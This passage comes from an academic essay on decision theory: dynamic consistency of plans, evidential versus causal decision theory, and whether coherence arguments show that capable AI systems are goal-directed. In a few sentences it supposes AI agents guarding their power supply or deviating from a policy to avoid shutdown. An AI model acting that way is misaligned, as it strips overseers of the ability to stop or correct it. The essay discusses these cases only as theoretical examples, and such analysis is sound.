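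This definition lets a plan that looked unacceptable at first become acceptable later. Huttegger and Rothfus allow this because a stricter definition would count some agents with incomplete preferences as inconsistent. Suppose the owner of the Fabergé egg can keep it, or move on to a choice between the wedding album and the egg less a dollar. At the start she rejects the plan that ends with the egg less a dollar, because she could keep the egg. But if she moves on, she has no preference between the two remaining options and may take either. In his dissertation, Rothfus argues that some preferences about risk cause trouble in sequential choice in a way that incomplete preferences don't. So dynamic consistency, at least in this form, doesn't provide the argument for completeness that the money pumps failed to.

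### A plan as a disjunction

Jeffrey's theory ranks propositions, so it can rank plans only if each plan is a proposition. One natural proposal is that a plan is the disjunction of the situations it may end in. "The grocer either way" is then "A or B", which means that she sells to the grocer. This amounts to reading the "if" in a plan as the material conditional, on which "if X, then Y" means "not X, or Y". The proposal needs only "and", "or" and "not", which Bolker's algebra already has.

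In *Dynamic Consistency in the Logic of Decision* (2020), Rothfus showed that on this proposal, an agent that maximizes desirability can be dynamically inconsistent. The merchant is an example:

V(A or B) = (0.05 × 0 + 0.45 × 10) / 0.5 = 9

V(C or D) = (0.45 × 1 + 0.05 × 11) / 0.5 = 2

The mixed plans are worth 5.5 each, so today her best plan is to sell to the grocer either way. Tomorrow she will prefer the auction whatever she hears, because C is better than A and D is better than B.

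The plan looks good today because selling to the grocer would be good news about the shipment. The chance that the shipment was on time is 90% if she sells to the grocer and only 10% if she sells at auction. Once she knows whether it is late, selling to the grocer gives her no further evidence about it, and she would get 1 more at auction.

It may seem odd that she expects to sell an on-time shipment to the grocer when she would prefer the auction. Perhaps good news puts her in a generous mood. But the problem doesn't depend on this. Suppose she is 99% sure that she will choose the auction in either case, so A and B have probability 0.005 each, and C and D have 0.495 each. The auction either way is now worth 6. But the plan "the grocer if late, the auction if on time" is worth

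V(A or D) = (0.005 × 0 + 0.495 × 11) / 0.5 = 10.89.

This plan rules out C, which is almost the only way she expects the shipment to be late. She ranks the plan first because a late shipment would be very unlikely if the plan were true. If the shipment is late anyway, she will drop the plan.

### Paying for a commitment

Huttegger and Rothfus point out that an agent who foresees a reversal like this may pay to commit itself. With the original probabilities, the merchant's prospects are worth 5.5 if she makes no commitment, but she values "I sell to the grocer" at 9. She might therefore pay a fee of 1 to make sure she sells to the grocer.

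If the shipment is late, she ends up with −1, whereas without the commitment she could have had 1 at auction or 0 from the grocer. If it is on time, she ends up with 9 instead of 11 or 10. Either way, she is worse off by at least the fee.

In *Discussion*, Skyrms (2016) considers Patrick Maher's objection to arguments of this kind, that an agent can see the sure loss coming and refuse to bet. Skyrms replies that the classical arguments contain no formal mistake. There is, though, a more specific reason to doubt that the merchant would pay. "I sign a contract with the grocer today" is a different proposition from "I sell to the grocer". If signing is no evidence about the shipment, it is worth only 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10 = 5 before the fee, less than the 5.5 she already has, so by Jeffrey's rule she should not sign. She would pay only if she valued the contract as if it were the disjunction. Her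 preferences about plans do reverse, but she loses by this only if she treats a whole plan as something she can choose today.

### Plans built from conditionals

Rothfus also proved that an agent that maximizes desirability never reverses its ranking of plans just because it has made a choice. The plans still possible after the choice already included that choice, so making it doesn't change their order. The ranking can reverse only after the agent learns something about the outside world, as when the merchant hears about her shipment.

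This suggests that the problem is how a plan connects the news to the response. Huttegger and Rothfus therefore replace the material conditional with the *indicative* conditional that Bradley added to Jeffrey's theory. The agent evaluates an indicative conditional by supposing that the "if" part is in fact true. A *subjunctive* conditional, by contrast, is about what would happen if that part were true, whether or not it is.

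Huttegger and Rothfus illustrate the difference between indicative and subjunctive conditionals with someone with very low self-esteem who is considering a job at a prestigious law firm. She is confident that the firm won't offer her the job. If she learned that it had, she would conclude that the job was less prestigious than she had thought and not worth taking. So she prefers "if they offer it, I decline" to "if they offer it, I accept". But she also thinks that accepting would be better if they *were* to offer her the job as she now imagines it. Huttegger and Rothfus think a plan should use the indicative because it is meant for what she may actually find out.

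They require two things of these conditionals:

- *Indicative Property.* "If X, then Y" is at least as desirable as "if X, then Z" exactly when "X and Y" is at least as desirable as "X and Z".
- *Additivity.* If exactly one of X₁, X₂, … must be true, then the desirability of "if X₁, then Y₁, and if X₂, then Y₂, and so on" is the sum of the desirabilities of the separate conditionals.

The material conditional violates the Indicative Property in the merchant's case. As a material conditional, "if the shipment is late, I sell to the grocer" means that the shipment is on time or she sells to the grocer, and its desirability is 5.05 / 0.55 = 9.18. The corresponding conditional for the auction has a lower desirability, 5.5 / 0.95 = 5.79, even though selling a late shipment at auction is better than selling it to the grocer.

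Huttegger and Rothfus prove that if planning conditionals meet both requirements, an agent that maximizes desirability is dynamically consistent. Suppose a plan is best just before a natural node. By Additivity, its desirability is the sum of the desirabilities of its conditionals. Each conditional must be at least as desirable as one with any other response to the same news, because otherwise swapping in the better response would improve the plan. By the Indicative Property, "X and the plan's response to X" is then at least as desirable as "X and any other response". When the agent learns X, it subtracts V(X) from the desirability of each, which doesn't change their order, so the rest of the plan is still best. The earlier result covers choice nodes. Huttegger and Rothfus add that neither requirement is enough alone.

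To apply this to the merchant, we need desirabilities for her conditionals. One assignment that meets both requirements multiplies the probability of the news by how much the response improves on the average for that news. A late shipment has an average desirability of 0.9, so "if late, the grocer" gets 0.5 × (0 − 0.9) = −0.45 and "if late, the auction" gets 0.5 × (1 − 0.9) = 0.05. An on-time shipment averages 10.1, so the grocer gets −0.05 and the auction gets 0.45. These numbers put the zero at the tautology, as Additivity requires. Adding 5.5 to each plan's total puts it back on the merchant's original scale:

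| Plan | As a disjunction | From indicative conditionals |
|---|---|---|
| Grocer either way | 9 | 5 |
| Auction either way | 2 | 6 |
| Grocer if late, auction if on time | 5.5 | 5.5 |
| Auction if late, grocer if on time | 5.5 | 5.5 |

Now the auction is best either way, and it stays best whatever she hears. She would get the same new values by giving each kind of news its own probability of 0.5, however she expects to respond to it.

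Huttegger and Rothfus also prove part of the converse. Suppose an agent likes "if X, then Y" at least as much as "if X, then Z", but strictly prefers "X and Z" to "X and Y". Huttegger and Rothfus construct a decision tree in which the agent learns whether X is true and, if it is, chooses between Y, Z and neither. Once the agent learns X, its ranking of the two plans reverses. This violates *preference stability*, which is stronger than dynamic consistency because it also covers plans that were never best. They defend the stronger condition by saying that an agent who fails to carry out its best plan should still prefer its second-best plan to its third. Because the proof relies on this condition, it doesn't show that every dynamically consistent agent must have the Indicative Property.

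So coherence over time needs structure that "and", "or" and "not" don't provide. With those connectives, the merchant can describe where a plan may end, but not which actions she will take in response to which events. An agent could satisfy the conditions of Bolker's theorem at every moment and still have no stable ranking of plans. Anyone who predicts that a capable agent will stick to long plans must also assume something about how it evaluates conditionals. In *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2015) find a similar gap for AI agents that are part of their environment and alternate between acting and observing. There are two natural ways to extend Jeffrey's kind of theory to these agents.

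The added structure also reduces the non-uniqueness in Bolker's theorem. The two conditionals in the merchant's auction plan are worth 0.05 and 0.45, and the plan is worth their sum, 0.5. If we redescribe her preferences with c = 0.1, the conditionals are worth 0.0498 and 0.4306, which add up to 0.4804, but the plan is worth 0.4762. Only c = 0 preserves the sum. So apart from the choice of unit, at most one of the descriptions that fit her ranking satisfies Additivity. This is another way in which Bradley's conditionals bring Jeffrey's theory closer to Savage's.

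### Good news and good effects

*Evidential decision theory* is the rule that an agent should choose the option with the highest desirability. According to Kment's *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, an option's choiceworthiness on this theory depends on its evidential connections to possible outcomes. On its main rival, *causal decision theory*, it depends on the agent's beliefs about the option's causal connections. Weirich (2015), in *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, frames the disagreement as whether rational choice aims for good news or good effects.

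Evidential and causal decision theory disagree about Newcomb's problem. An agent may take either an opaque box alone or both that box and a transparent one containing $1,000. A reliable predictor has put $1 million in the opaque box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box, and has otherwise left it empty. Taking only the opaque box is strong evidence that it contains the million, so evidential decision theory recommends doing so. But the predictor has already filled the box or left it empty, and in either case the agent gets $1,000 more by taking both. Causal theorists therefore take both boxes and reject desirability as a guide to action.

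Their reason also counts against the merchant's plan to sell to the grocer either way, which was good news about the shipment but left her worse off in both cases. But the merchant hears about the shipment before she sells, and by then evidential decision theory also recommends the auction, whereas the agent in Newcomb's problem has to choose before looking in the box.

Huttegger and Rothfus think their theorem matters to causal theorists anyway, because many of them accept desirability as a measure of how good a piece of news is. If one plan is better news than another today, it should still be better news tomorrow, when the agent has learned only things that both plans took into account.

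Ahmed (2018), in *Sequential Choice and the Agent's Perspective*, argues that causal decision theory leads to a guaranteed loss in some sequences of choices. Schwarz, in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory (EDC, ch.s 7 and 8)*, discusses an example from Ahmed's 2014 book. The transparent box is now empty, and the opaque box contains $100 if the predictor expected the agent to take only that box. After choosing, but before seeing inside the opaque box, the agent must bet on whether the prediction was right. A bet that it was right wins $25 or loses $75, and a bet that it was wrong wins $75 or loses $25.

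| Choices | Predicted one box | Predicted both boxes |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet "right" | $125 | −$75 |
| One box, bet "wrong" | $75 | $75 |
| Both boxes, bet "right" | $25 | $25 |
| Both boxes, bet "wrong" | $175 | −$25 |

An agent who trusts the predictor will bet "right" at the second stage. If it took one box, it would have done $50 better by taking both and betting "wrong", whatever the predictor expected. If it took both, it would have done $50 better by taking one and betting "wrong". This is awkward for causal theorists, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem because that is guaranteed to be better.

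Schwarz replies that an agent controls only its present choice and should treat its later choices like those of another person. As in the twins' prisoners' dilemma, two choices can each be the best available and together give a worse result than another pair would have. An agent that takes one box may know that taking both and betting "wrong" would be better, but it can't now make itself bet "wrong" later.

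Some causal agents also change their plans when they receive no new information from nature. Schwarz's *More on dynamic consistency in CDT* describes an agent that may press a first button and then a second. If a predictor expected the agent to press only the first, the agent gets $15 for pressing neither and $12 otherwise. If the predictor expected anything else, the agent gets $10 for pressing both and nothing otherwise. At the start, pressing both, for $10, is the only plan that still looks best once the agent has settled on it. If the agent settled on pressing only the first, it would expect $12 but see that pressing neither would get it $15.

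Once the agent has pressed the first button, however, it can no longer press neither, so it can settle on leaving the second alone and expect $12. Some causal theorists, including Schwarz, recommend the best option that an agent can settle on in this way, so an agent who follows them drops its plan. An evidential agent would plan from the start to press only the first button and would stick to that plan.

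Evidential decision theory has no general advantage over causal decision theory in sequential choices. Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain't Evidentialists Rich?*, describes a sequential case in which it predictably does worse. Both theories have been charged with inconsistency, but *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues that the assumptions behind those charges make every theory that satisfies two attractive postulates inconsistent too.

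Rothfus offers causal theorists a way to avoid dynamic inconsistency. Under his principle of *Autonomy*, a rational agent takes its acts to be evidence only for what it thinks they cause. He proves that causal agents who satisfy Autonomy are dynamically consistent. They also make the same choices as agents who maximize desirability. But Autonomy rules out the beliefs that create Newcomb's problem, and an agent dealing with a reliable predictor, or with a close copy of itself, may have good evidence for those beliefs.

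### Whether rationality requires keeping plans

Huttegger and Rothfus acknowledge that some philosophers, including Brian Hedden, don't think it is irrational to be open to sure losses over time. DiGiovanni defends this position in *Against dynamic consistency*, using Hedden's idea of *time-slice rationality*. On this view, a person at different times is in principle no more a single decision-maker than several different people are. If the merchant chooses well today by today's preferences, and well tomorrow by tomorrow's, the conflict between the two choices is not a fault in either.

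Huttegger and Rothfus reply that an agent may still have practical reasons to arrange its attitudes to avoid these losses. But as with money pumps, those reasons apply only if someone actually offers the costly bets or contracts. The merchant also had a reason to turn hers down.

An agent can also keep to a plan without ranking it first at every step. Steele's *Dynamic Decision Theory* distinguishes *sophisticated* agents, who work backward from what they expect to choose later, from *resolute* agents, who also give weight to the past. Thornley's policy of never taking anything worse than an option already turned down is resolute in this sense. Being resolute helps only if the plan was good. If the merchant valued her plans as disjunctions and then stuck to the one she ranked highest, she would sell to the grocer and be worse off by 1 whether or not the shipment was late.

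## Why any behavior maximizes some utility, and what would rule that out

The merchant who stuck to the grocer did worse by 1, but only by the values we gave her. Someone who saw the sale without knowing those values could suppose that she likes the grocer or cares about keeping her plans. In either case, she did as well as possible. In 2018, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah argued that any pattern of behavior, however pointless, can be explained this way because it maximizes some utility function. If step three of the argument about AI means only that some utility function fits what a capable system does, then it is true of every system, and we can't use it to predict what a system will do or to support step four, that capable agents are goal-directed.

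### Shah's construction

An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of what it observes and does, and a *policy* is a rule that picks the next act given the trajectory so far. Let f be the policy the agent follows. Let the utility of a complete trajectory be 1 if every act in it is the one f prescribes, and 0 otherwise. An agent that follows f is certain to get a utility of 1 whatever it observes, and any departure from f results in 0. So following f maximizes expected utility.

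*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (2018), a plan for training AI systems on human feedback, had offered almost the same function as proof that a suitable reward function exists. It considers the set of trajectories in which an agent behaves as people want. If there are any, we can reward the agent every few steps exactly when its record so far belongs to the set, and an agent that maximizes this reward will behave well. The paper adds that a learned reward model may be too small to represent the function, or may generalize badly from limited feedback.

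Shah's formula gives a point for each action that matches f. This fails if the agent can affect how long it runs, because it might take one action that doesn't match f to prevent a shutdown, then earn more points in total by running longer. Scoring the trajectory as a whole avoids this.

Suppose a woman pays a dealer a cent to swap an apple for a banana, another to swap the banana for a cherry, and another to swap the cherry for an apple. If the outcomes are the fruit and money she ends up with, the dealer has exploited her, because she has an apple again and three fewer cents. No utilities for the three fruits fit her trades, since each fruit would have to be worth more than the one before it, and the apple would have to be worth more than itself. But if the outcomes are trajectories, meaning whole sequences of events, her trades maximize a utility function that ranks "apple, banana, cherry,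 apple, with three cents paid" highest. If she makes one trade a day, a less contrived utility function also works, on which she likes bananas best on Monday, cherries on Tuesday and apples on Wednesday.

Shah's best-known example is a robot that only twitches, as it might if its motors were wired to a random number generator. It would let anybody unplug it, whereas a robot that wanted to twitch as much as possible might guard its power supply. If somebody did unplug it, the trajectory that ends with the unplugging would be the one that scores 1. The robot therefore maximizes expected utility perfectly, but it has no goal in the ordinary sense and poses none of the dangers that Omohundro predicted for his chess robot.

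Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem doesn't rule out such cases, because most of its conditions concern lotteries. If each policy leads to one trajectory for certain, the theorem requires little more than that the agent's ranking of trajectories be transitive. An observer who sees the agent produce a single trajectory can always construct such a ranking with that trajectory at the top.

Later work mostly accepts the point. *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems* (2024) notes that expected utility can trivially describe any behavior if utility is assigned to trajectories. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) concludes that coherence alone is uninformative, and that stronger results usually need further assumptions, such as limits on the utility functions an agent may have. Shah thinks people are likely to build goal-directed systems, but he denies that the theorems show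 this.

### The same construction without outcomes

Jeffrey's theory has no list of trajectories to score, so it might seem to avoid the problem. It doesn't. Let F be the proposition "my acts follow policy f", and let

V(X) = P(F given X).

On this definition, a proposition is good news to the extent that it is a sign of following f. For incompatible A and B, the ordinary rules of probability give

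P(F given A or B) = [P(A) × P(F given A) + P(B) × P(F given B)] / [P(A) + P(B)],

which is the desirability rule, so V obeys averaging. Any act that departs from f makes F false and has desirability 0. An act that f prescribes has positive desirability as long as F is still possible. So an agent that has followed f up to now maximizes desirability by continuing to follow it.

For the fruit trader, F is "I accept all three offers". Suppose an observer describes her as 90% likely to accept each offer, whatever she did before:

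| Proposition | V |
|---|---|
| I accept all three offers | 1 |
| I accept the first two | 0.9 |
| I accept the first | 0.81 |
| The tautology | 0.729 |
| I refuse the first | 0 |

The tautology is true whether she accepts or refuses the first offer, so its desirability is the probability-weighted average of those two options, 0.9 × 0.81 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.729. At each offer she prefers to accept. This V also meets Bolker's other conditions on preference whenever P is suitable, because probability times desirability is P(F and X), which adds up over incompatible propositions just as probability does.

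For the construction to work, F must belong to the algebra, and each act that f prescribes must leave F possible. Demski's procrastinator, which never presses its button, fails the first requirement. Its F is "I never press", which has probability zero for that agent and is therefore missing from Bolker's algebra.

We can repair this by valuing each act separately. Let Fₙ be "my nth act is the one f prescribes", and let V(X) be the sum of P(Fₙ given X) / 3ⁿ over all n. V still obeys the desirability rule, because each term does. At its nth choice, the agent gains 1/3ⁿ by following f, and all its later acts together can add at most half of that, so it prefers to follow f. This also works for an agent that has already departed from f, and it removes the incentive to depart once in order to run longer. The construction requires only the propositions about single acts. An observer who only wants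 some P and V that fit the agent's behavior doesn't have to use the agent's real beliefs.

When V is P(F given X), even the ranking of every proposition doesn't determine what probability the agent assigns to following f. We can multiply the trader's probabilities for all possibilities in which F is true by one positive number and the rest by another, choosing the numbers so that the total stays at 1. This multiplies the odds of F given any proposition by the same factor, so the ranking doesn't change. Her preferences are therefore equally consistent with her being 1%, 73% or 99% confident that she will complete the circle.

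### What could refute it

V ranks many propositions besides those about the trader's acts. If inheriting her aunt's house would have no bearing on whether she accepts the three offers, "my aunt leaves me her house" has desirability 0.729, the same as the tautology, so she should be indifferent to the news. "The dealer locks the door until I have accepted all three offers" guarantees F, so it should be the best news she could get. If she would be pleased about the house or alarmed about the door, V is not her desirability function, however well it fits her trades.

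An observer can patch V, for instance by adding a small bonus for the house that doesn't change which offers she accepts. After enough patches of this kind, he is describing what she wants rather than inventing a utility function. But some rankings can't be patched. Suppose her aunt will leave her at most one of a house and a car. If she would rather hear "I get the house or the car" than either "I get the house" or "I get the car", she violates averaging, so no P and V fit her preferences.

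So the claim that an agent maximizes desirability has content if the agent really has preferences between propositions other than its own acts. Bolker's theorem starts from such preferences, whereas Shah's construction starts from behavior and defines a ranking to fit it. The twitching robot has no attitude toward houses or locked doors, so there is no ranking for Bolker's theorem to represent.

Choices provide little of this evidence. The merchant's choice between road and rail shows which she prefers, but she can't choose "the shipment is on time", so her choices don't show directly how she ranks it. Even among acts, we see which option she takes but not how she ranks the rest. Averaging compares "road or rail" with each of the two, and she can't do "road or rail" without doing one of them. She could let the carrier decide, but "I let the carrier decide" is a more specific proposition than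 "road or rail" and may be evidence about other things. Anyone who claims that a system maximizes desirability in Jeffrey's sense therefore needs another way to learn its preferences, such as asking it, which has its own difficulties.

### Limits on what an agent may care about

Philosophers knew about this problem before anyone applied it to AI. *Rational preference* (1996) argues that choices alone can't reveal intransitive preferences. The trader accepts a banana on Monday and gives one up on Tuesday, but she makes these choices at different times and from different options, so an observer can always treat the two bananas as different outcomes. The article proposes asking people whether they had such differences in mind. If the trader says no, her own answer shows that her preferences are inconsistent.

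Under Broome's stricter test, two outcomes count as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If nothing could justify preferring an apple that has gone around the circle to one that hasn't, they are the same outcome, and the trader's preferences are intransitive. Broome uses this against philosophers who follow Hume in holding that reason requires consistency but doesn't limit what people may want. Without some limit, he argues, the consistency requirement rules nothing out. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2017) argues that this doesn't refute the Humean view. Standard decision theory, it says, assumes that the description of a choice already captures everything relevant to the agent, so the theory can't be used to judge whether the description is legitimate. The article recommends a separate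 theory of how to represent decisions.

Neither reply helps the argument about AI much. A theorist who must first supply the right description faces the same circularity as one who must list the final outcomes. And an AI system could easily violate Broome's limit, just as it could Gustafsson's limit on what the professor may care about.

A restriction of this kind also brings back final outcomes, which Jeffrey left out. To state it in his theory, we would pick some propositions, such as "I end up with an apple and five dollars", and require that anything more specific be exactly as desirable. The trader would then not care how she came by the apple, so paying to go around the circle would be a loss. Bolker's conditions allow this, since atomlessness requires every possible proposition to split into more specific ones but lets those be equally desirable. But a proposition that settles everything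 the agent cares about is a final outcome in Gustafsson's sense. In Jeffrey's theory, the existence of such outcomes is an assumption about what a particular agent wants, and it could be false.

### Rewards that depend on the current state

In reinforcement learning, a system receives a number called a reward at each step and learns to maximize the total, usually with later rewards discounted. Engineers mostly use *Markov* rewards, which depend on the current state and perhaps the latest action, but not on earlier history. Requiring rewards to be Markov looks like a natural way to exclude Shah's function.

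In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) worked out what that hypothesis assumes. If an agent's preferences over trajectories satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions, a reward function always exists, because the reward for each step can be the change it makes in the utility of the whole record. But calculating that reward may require a complete memory of the past. A reward that depends only on the latest observation and act requires a further axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. Under this axiom, putting the same step in front of two continuations multiplies the strength of the agent's preference between them by a number γ that depends only on that step.

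A trader who values only the complete circle of fruit violates this axiom. After the first swap, she strongly prefers making the other two to doing nothing, because they complete the circle. Without the first swap, the other two don't complete anything, so she is indifferent between making them and doing nothing. No γ turns indifference into a strong preference. Violating the axiom isn't obviously irrational, though. Someone who enjoys the end of a novel only after reading the beginning also violates it.

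The restriction is also weaker than it looks, because a different reward makes the same trades optimal. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) proves that any policy that depends only on the current state is optimal for some Markov reward, such as one that gives 0 for the policy's prescribed act in each state and −1 for any other. The trader's policy depends only on which fruit she has, since she always pays for the next one, so we can make it optimal by giving her −1 whenever she refuses a trade and 0 otherwise.

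No Markov reward can make certain sets of policies optimal without making others optimal too. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a robot on a grid whose task is "always move in the same direction". The robot may always go left, right, up or down, but it mustn't mix directions. If a reward makes all four policies optimal, then every direction is optimal on every square, and a robot that moves at random collects just as much reward. The reward can't penalize a change of direction because it doesn't depend on the previous move.

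Such cases are common, at least in small environments. Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting, mostly in environments with four states and three acts. In nearly all settings, some of the sets had no suitable reward. A reward existed less often when the policies in a set differed more from one another. But someone observing a single system sees only one policy, so they can almost never use this result to show that the system maximizes nothing.

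To rule out the fruit circle, we have to remove acts from the reward as well. If the reward is the value of the fruit the trader has, minus what she has just paid, she would do better to stop at whichever fruit she likes best. This assumes that she doesn't enjoy getting poorer, and it depends on what counts as a state. A complete physical description of the shop on Wednesday includes the dealer's ledger and the trader's memories, so a utility function on physical states can still reward her for having gone around the circle. Shah similarly doubts that moving from trajectories to world states rescues the argument unless the states are very coarse and include only the features that people care about.

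### Behavior in other circumstances

One of Shah's critics objected that the construction works less well when we know what a system would do in situations that don't arise. Shah agreed that the claim is no longer vacuous given such *counterfactual* behavior. This is true only if we also limit what utilities can depend on. A policy prescribes an act for every trajectory, including those that never happen, so Shah's function fits all the counterfactual behavior too.

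Suppose a mouse has learned its way around two mazes, each with a left door, a right door, a left arm and a right arm. In the straight maze, each door leads to the arm on its own side, and in the crossed maze, each leads to the opposite arm. A mouse that always takes the left door ends up in the left arm of the straight maze and the right arm of the crossed one. If its utility depends only on which arm it reaches, no utility function makes both choices strictly best, because the first requires the left arm to be better and the second requires it to be worse. A mouse that switches doors to reach the left arm every time does fit such a function. With utility restricted in this way, the claim that a mouse maximizes some utility can be false, and it is false of the mouse that looks more like a mechanism.

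If utility may also depend on the door, the rigid mouse passes, because we can assign 0 to the left door and −1 to the right. If utility may depend on the whole trajectory, including how the mouse found out which maze it was in, both mice pass whatever they do. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that some tasks have a suitable Markov reward in each of several environments, but no single Markov reward that works in all of them.

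The critic's example was the bacterium *E. coli*, which has to use limited resources efficiently as it swims in search of food. If we say in advance what its resources are and assume that it has no preference about how it uses them, the claim that it maximizes something makes predictions that an experiment could contradict. Shah accepted this too, and he thinks it is often easy to say what counts as a resource for a particular system. He was criticizing the abstract argument, which assumes only that a future AI is intelligent or consistent, and therefore has no counterfactual behavior to examine and no list of resources.

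### Short descriptions

Shah's function is a poor theory of the twitching robot because nobody can write it down without first knowing how the robot will twitch. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah on LessWrong, gives a definition based on this point: a system is goal-directed if the shortest program that predicts it models it as an expected utility maximizer. To predict the robot, a program that prints "twitch" over and over is shorter than one that models the world, works out the consequences of every possible twitch and picks the one with the highest score. A chess program's moves are usually easier to predict by asking what would help it win than by tracing its code by hand.

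*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) contains an earlier version of this test. A *device* is a direct rule from inputs to outputs, and an *agent* is a system that we describe by what it optimizes. An observer starts by giving the two possibilities equal probability, then uses Bayes' rule to revise those probabilities based on what the system does. A falling stone is simpler to describe as a device, because "it wants to reach the ground" doesn't explain why its path is a parabola. A thermostat is about equally simple to describe either way. The neural network that proposed moves for the Go program AlphaGo can play well without any search, so it could be taken for a device, but it is simpler to describe as an agent because "it wants to win" is far shorter than a list of its weights.

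They tried the test on a triangle moving around a grid with four colored balloons. A device reacted to the square in front of it and its own last move, while an agent headed for one of the balloons and sometimes made mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the probability that it was an agent fell to about four in a billion. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the probability that it was a device fell to about one in a thousand. The triangle still counted as an agent when it took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away.

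These verdicts depended heavily on which goals the test allowed. On one run the triangle seemed to head for the magenta balloon and then turned toward the green one. This path was about 700 trillion times more likely under the agent description than under the device description if the agent could change goals, but about a trillion times less likely if it couldn't. The triangle that ran in circles counted as a device because none of the four permitted goals was "run in this circle". If the experimenters had added that goal, the agent description would have fit about as well as the device description.

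If the test permits every utility function that a program can compute, and only length matters, it can favor describing something as an agent or as a device by at most a fixed amount. Orseau and colleagues point out that describing an agent as a device adds at most the length of an interpreter, a program that turns goals into acts. Shah's construction gives a similar limit in the other direction, since adding a line such as "score 1 for doing what this program does" turns any device into an agent. The size of the fixed amount depends on the programming language. People who use different languages will disagree only by a constant, as the post on LessWrong says, but the difference they are trying to measure is also no bigger than a constant.

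Orseau and colleagues anticipate part of the problem. If a device's computing time counts against it but an agent's planning does not, everything may look like an agent. They suggest counting each bit of a goal's description twice. This would penalize Shah's function for a complicated policy, but the theory gives no reason to count each bit twice rather than three times.

Limits on computing power don't exclude Shah's function either. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* reports Camara's (2022) result that, for a large class of utility functions, no agent can feasibly compute choices that obey the axioms. But maximizing Shah's function is no harder than following f, which the agent already does.

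Shah replied that using the post's definition to argue that AI is dangerous would prove too much. Many people without technical training understand a laptop best by supposing that it wants something, but they shouldn't worry that it will take over the world. A defender answered that a definition of goal-directedness should include mice without implying that mice are dangerous, and that a system is more dangerous the better an optimizer it is under its best description. Another commenter found the definition hard to apply to a proposed design. Someone would have to work out how the design behaves to learn whether its shortest description is a utility maximizer, and could then check directly whether it deceives people.

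### The agent's own concepts

Every restriction so far leaves the observer something to choose: the reasonable preferences, the states, the resources, or the language. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) makes this choice explicit. It measures how well a system's decisions fit the hypothesis that the system is optimizing a given utility function. When the utility function is unknown, the observer picks a variable, such as whether a mouse gets the cheese, and considers every utility function of that variable. If the observer picked the whole trajectory instead, any fixed policy would fit some utility function perfectly, for the reason Shah gives.

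Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, conclude that no objective measure of goal-directedness exists. A mouse heading for cheese might want this piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later. In general, they see no good way to tell whether a system's goal is described by some list of propositions or by that list plus one more. On their view, such a measure shows only how well an observer's model fits the system. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, is more hopeful. He thinks people who object to talk of goals in software deserve a mathematical answer, with definitions of goal and belief precise enough to measure whether an AI system has either.

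Jeffrey's theory suggests another way to limit the observer's freedom, because its propositions are supposed to be ones the agent itself can consider. If a mouse has no concept of buffalo cheese, it can't want buffalo cheese in particular, which answers one of Rajcic and Søgaard's questions. An algebra limited to propositions the mouse can consider would depend on facts about the mouse rather than on how an observer prefers to describe it.

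Finding those facts is difficult, because a mouse that can't tell two cheeses apart makes the same choices as a mouse that can and doesn't care. An experimenter could separate the two cases by putting water behind a door marked with one cheese and nothing behind a door marked with the other. A mouse that learns which door to use can tell the cheeses apart, even if it likes them equally. For an artificial neural network, researchers can also train *probes*, small classifiers meant to read information from its internal activity. Rajcic and Søgaard object that probes for goals also rest on assumptions about what the internal states mean and whether goals can be written down as a list. But whether a system can distinguish two things is a narrower question than what it wants, and it seems easier to answer without assuming much about its goals. So the restriction is more principled than the others,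 though the observer still has to decide which tests to run.

Limiting the algebra to the trader's own concepts doesn't rule out F, however, because F is just "I accept the first offer, and the second, and the third". Jeffrey's theory can guide her choices only if her acts are among the propositions she ranks, and a Boolean algebra that contains her acts also contains their combinations. The same holds for a longer policy if it involves finitely many acts and observations that she has concepts for.

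It might exclude F for a policy so long and patternless that the trader couldn't take it in. An agent with limited memory doesn't have every combination that a full Boolean algebra contains, and no trader could grasp a proposition that lists the right response to millions of possible trajectories. For simple policies, like going around a circle or always taking the left door, the agent may well understand F, but we still need to know whether it cares about F. We can't tell that from the trader's purchases, though we might from her reaction to the locked door.

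## From coherent preferences to goal-directed behavior

If the fruit trader doesn't care about completing the circle, she is wasting money, even though some utility function fits her trades. Katja Grace uses this kind of case to defend a version of step four in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021). She agrees with Shah that a coherent agent, meaning one whose preferences fit an expected-utility calculation, could behave in any way at all. But coherence can still make some behavior more likely. An agent that looks coherent from outside also has a reason to change if its actual preferences conflict.

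### Pressure toward coherence

In one of Grace's examples, a program called Assistant-Bot buys its owner a gym membership for $5 a week. It upgrades to a $7 membership that adds morning classes, then takes a $1 discount for using the gym only in the evenings. The owner now pays $6 for a membership that is no better than the $5 one. If the bot wants its owner to have a good membership and to have money, but weighs these differently in each comparison, then by its own standards it is giving away a dollar a week and has a reason to change how it chooses. An observer could instead suppose that the bot wanted exactly this series of deals, or that it likes agreeing to things.

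She compares this with two couples in parked cars. One couple is happy to sit there, and the other can't agree whether to climb a mountain or swim in the sea. Neither car is moving, but the second will probably drive off once its couple settles the argument.

The pressure toward coherence could work in three ways. An agent could revise its own preferences, its designers or a selection process could favor coherence, or coherent agents could outcompete incoherent ones. According to AI Impacts, the first requires that the agent can detect the inconsistency and change its preferences, and that the likely loss is large enough to make the change worthwhile. The agent must also treat the loss as a reason to become coherent, instead of concluding that losing the money was good because each trade was good.

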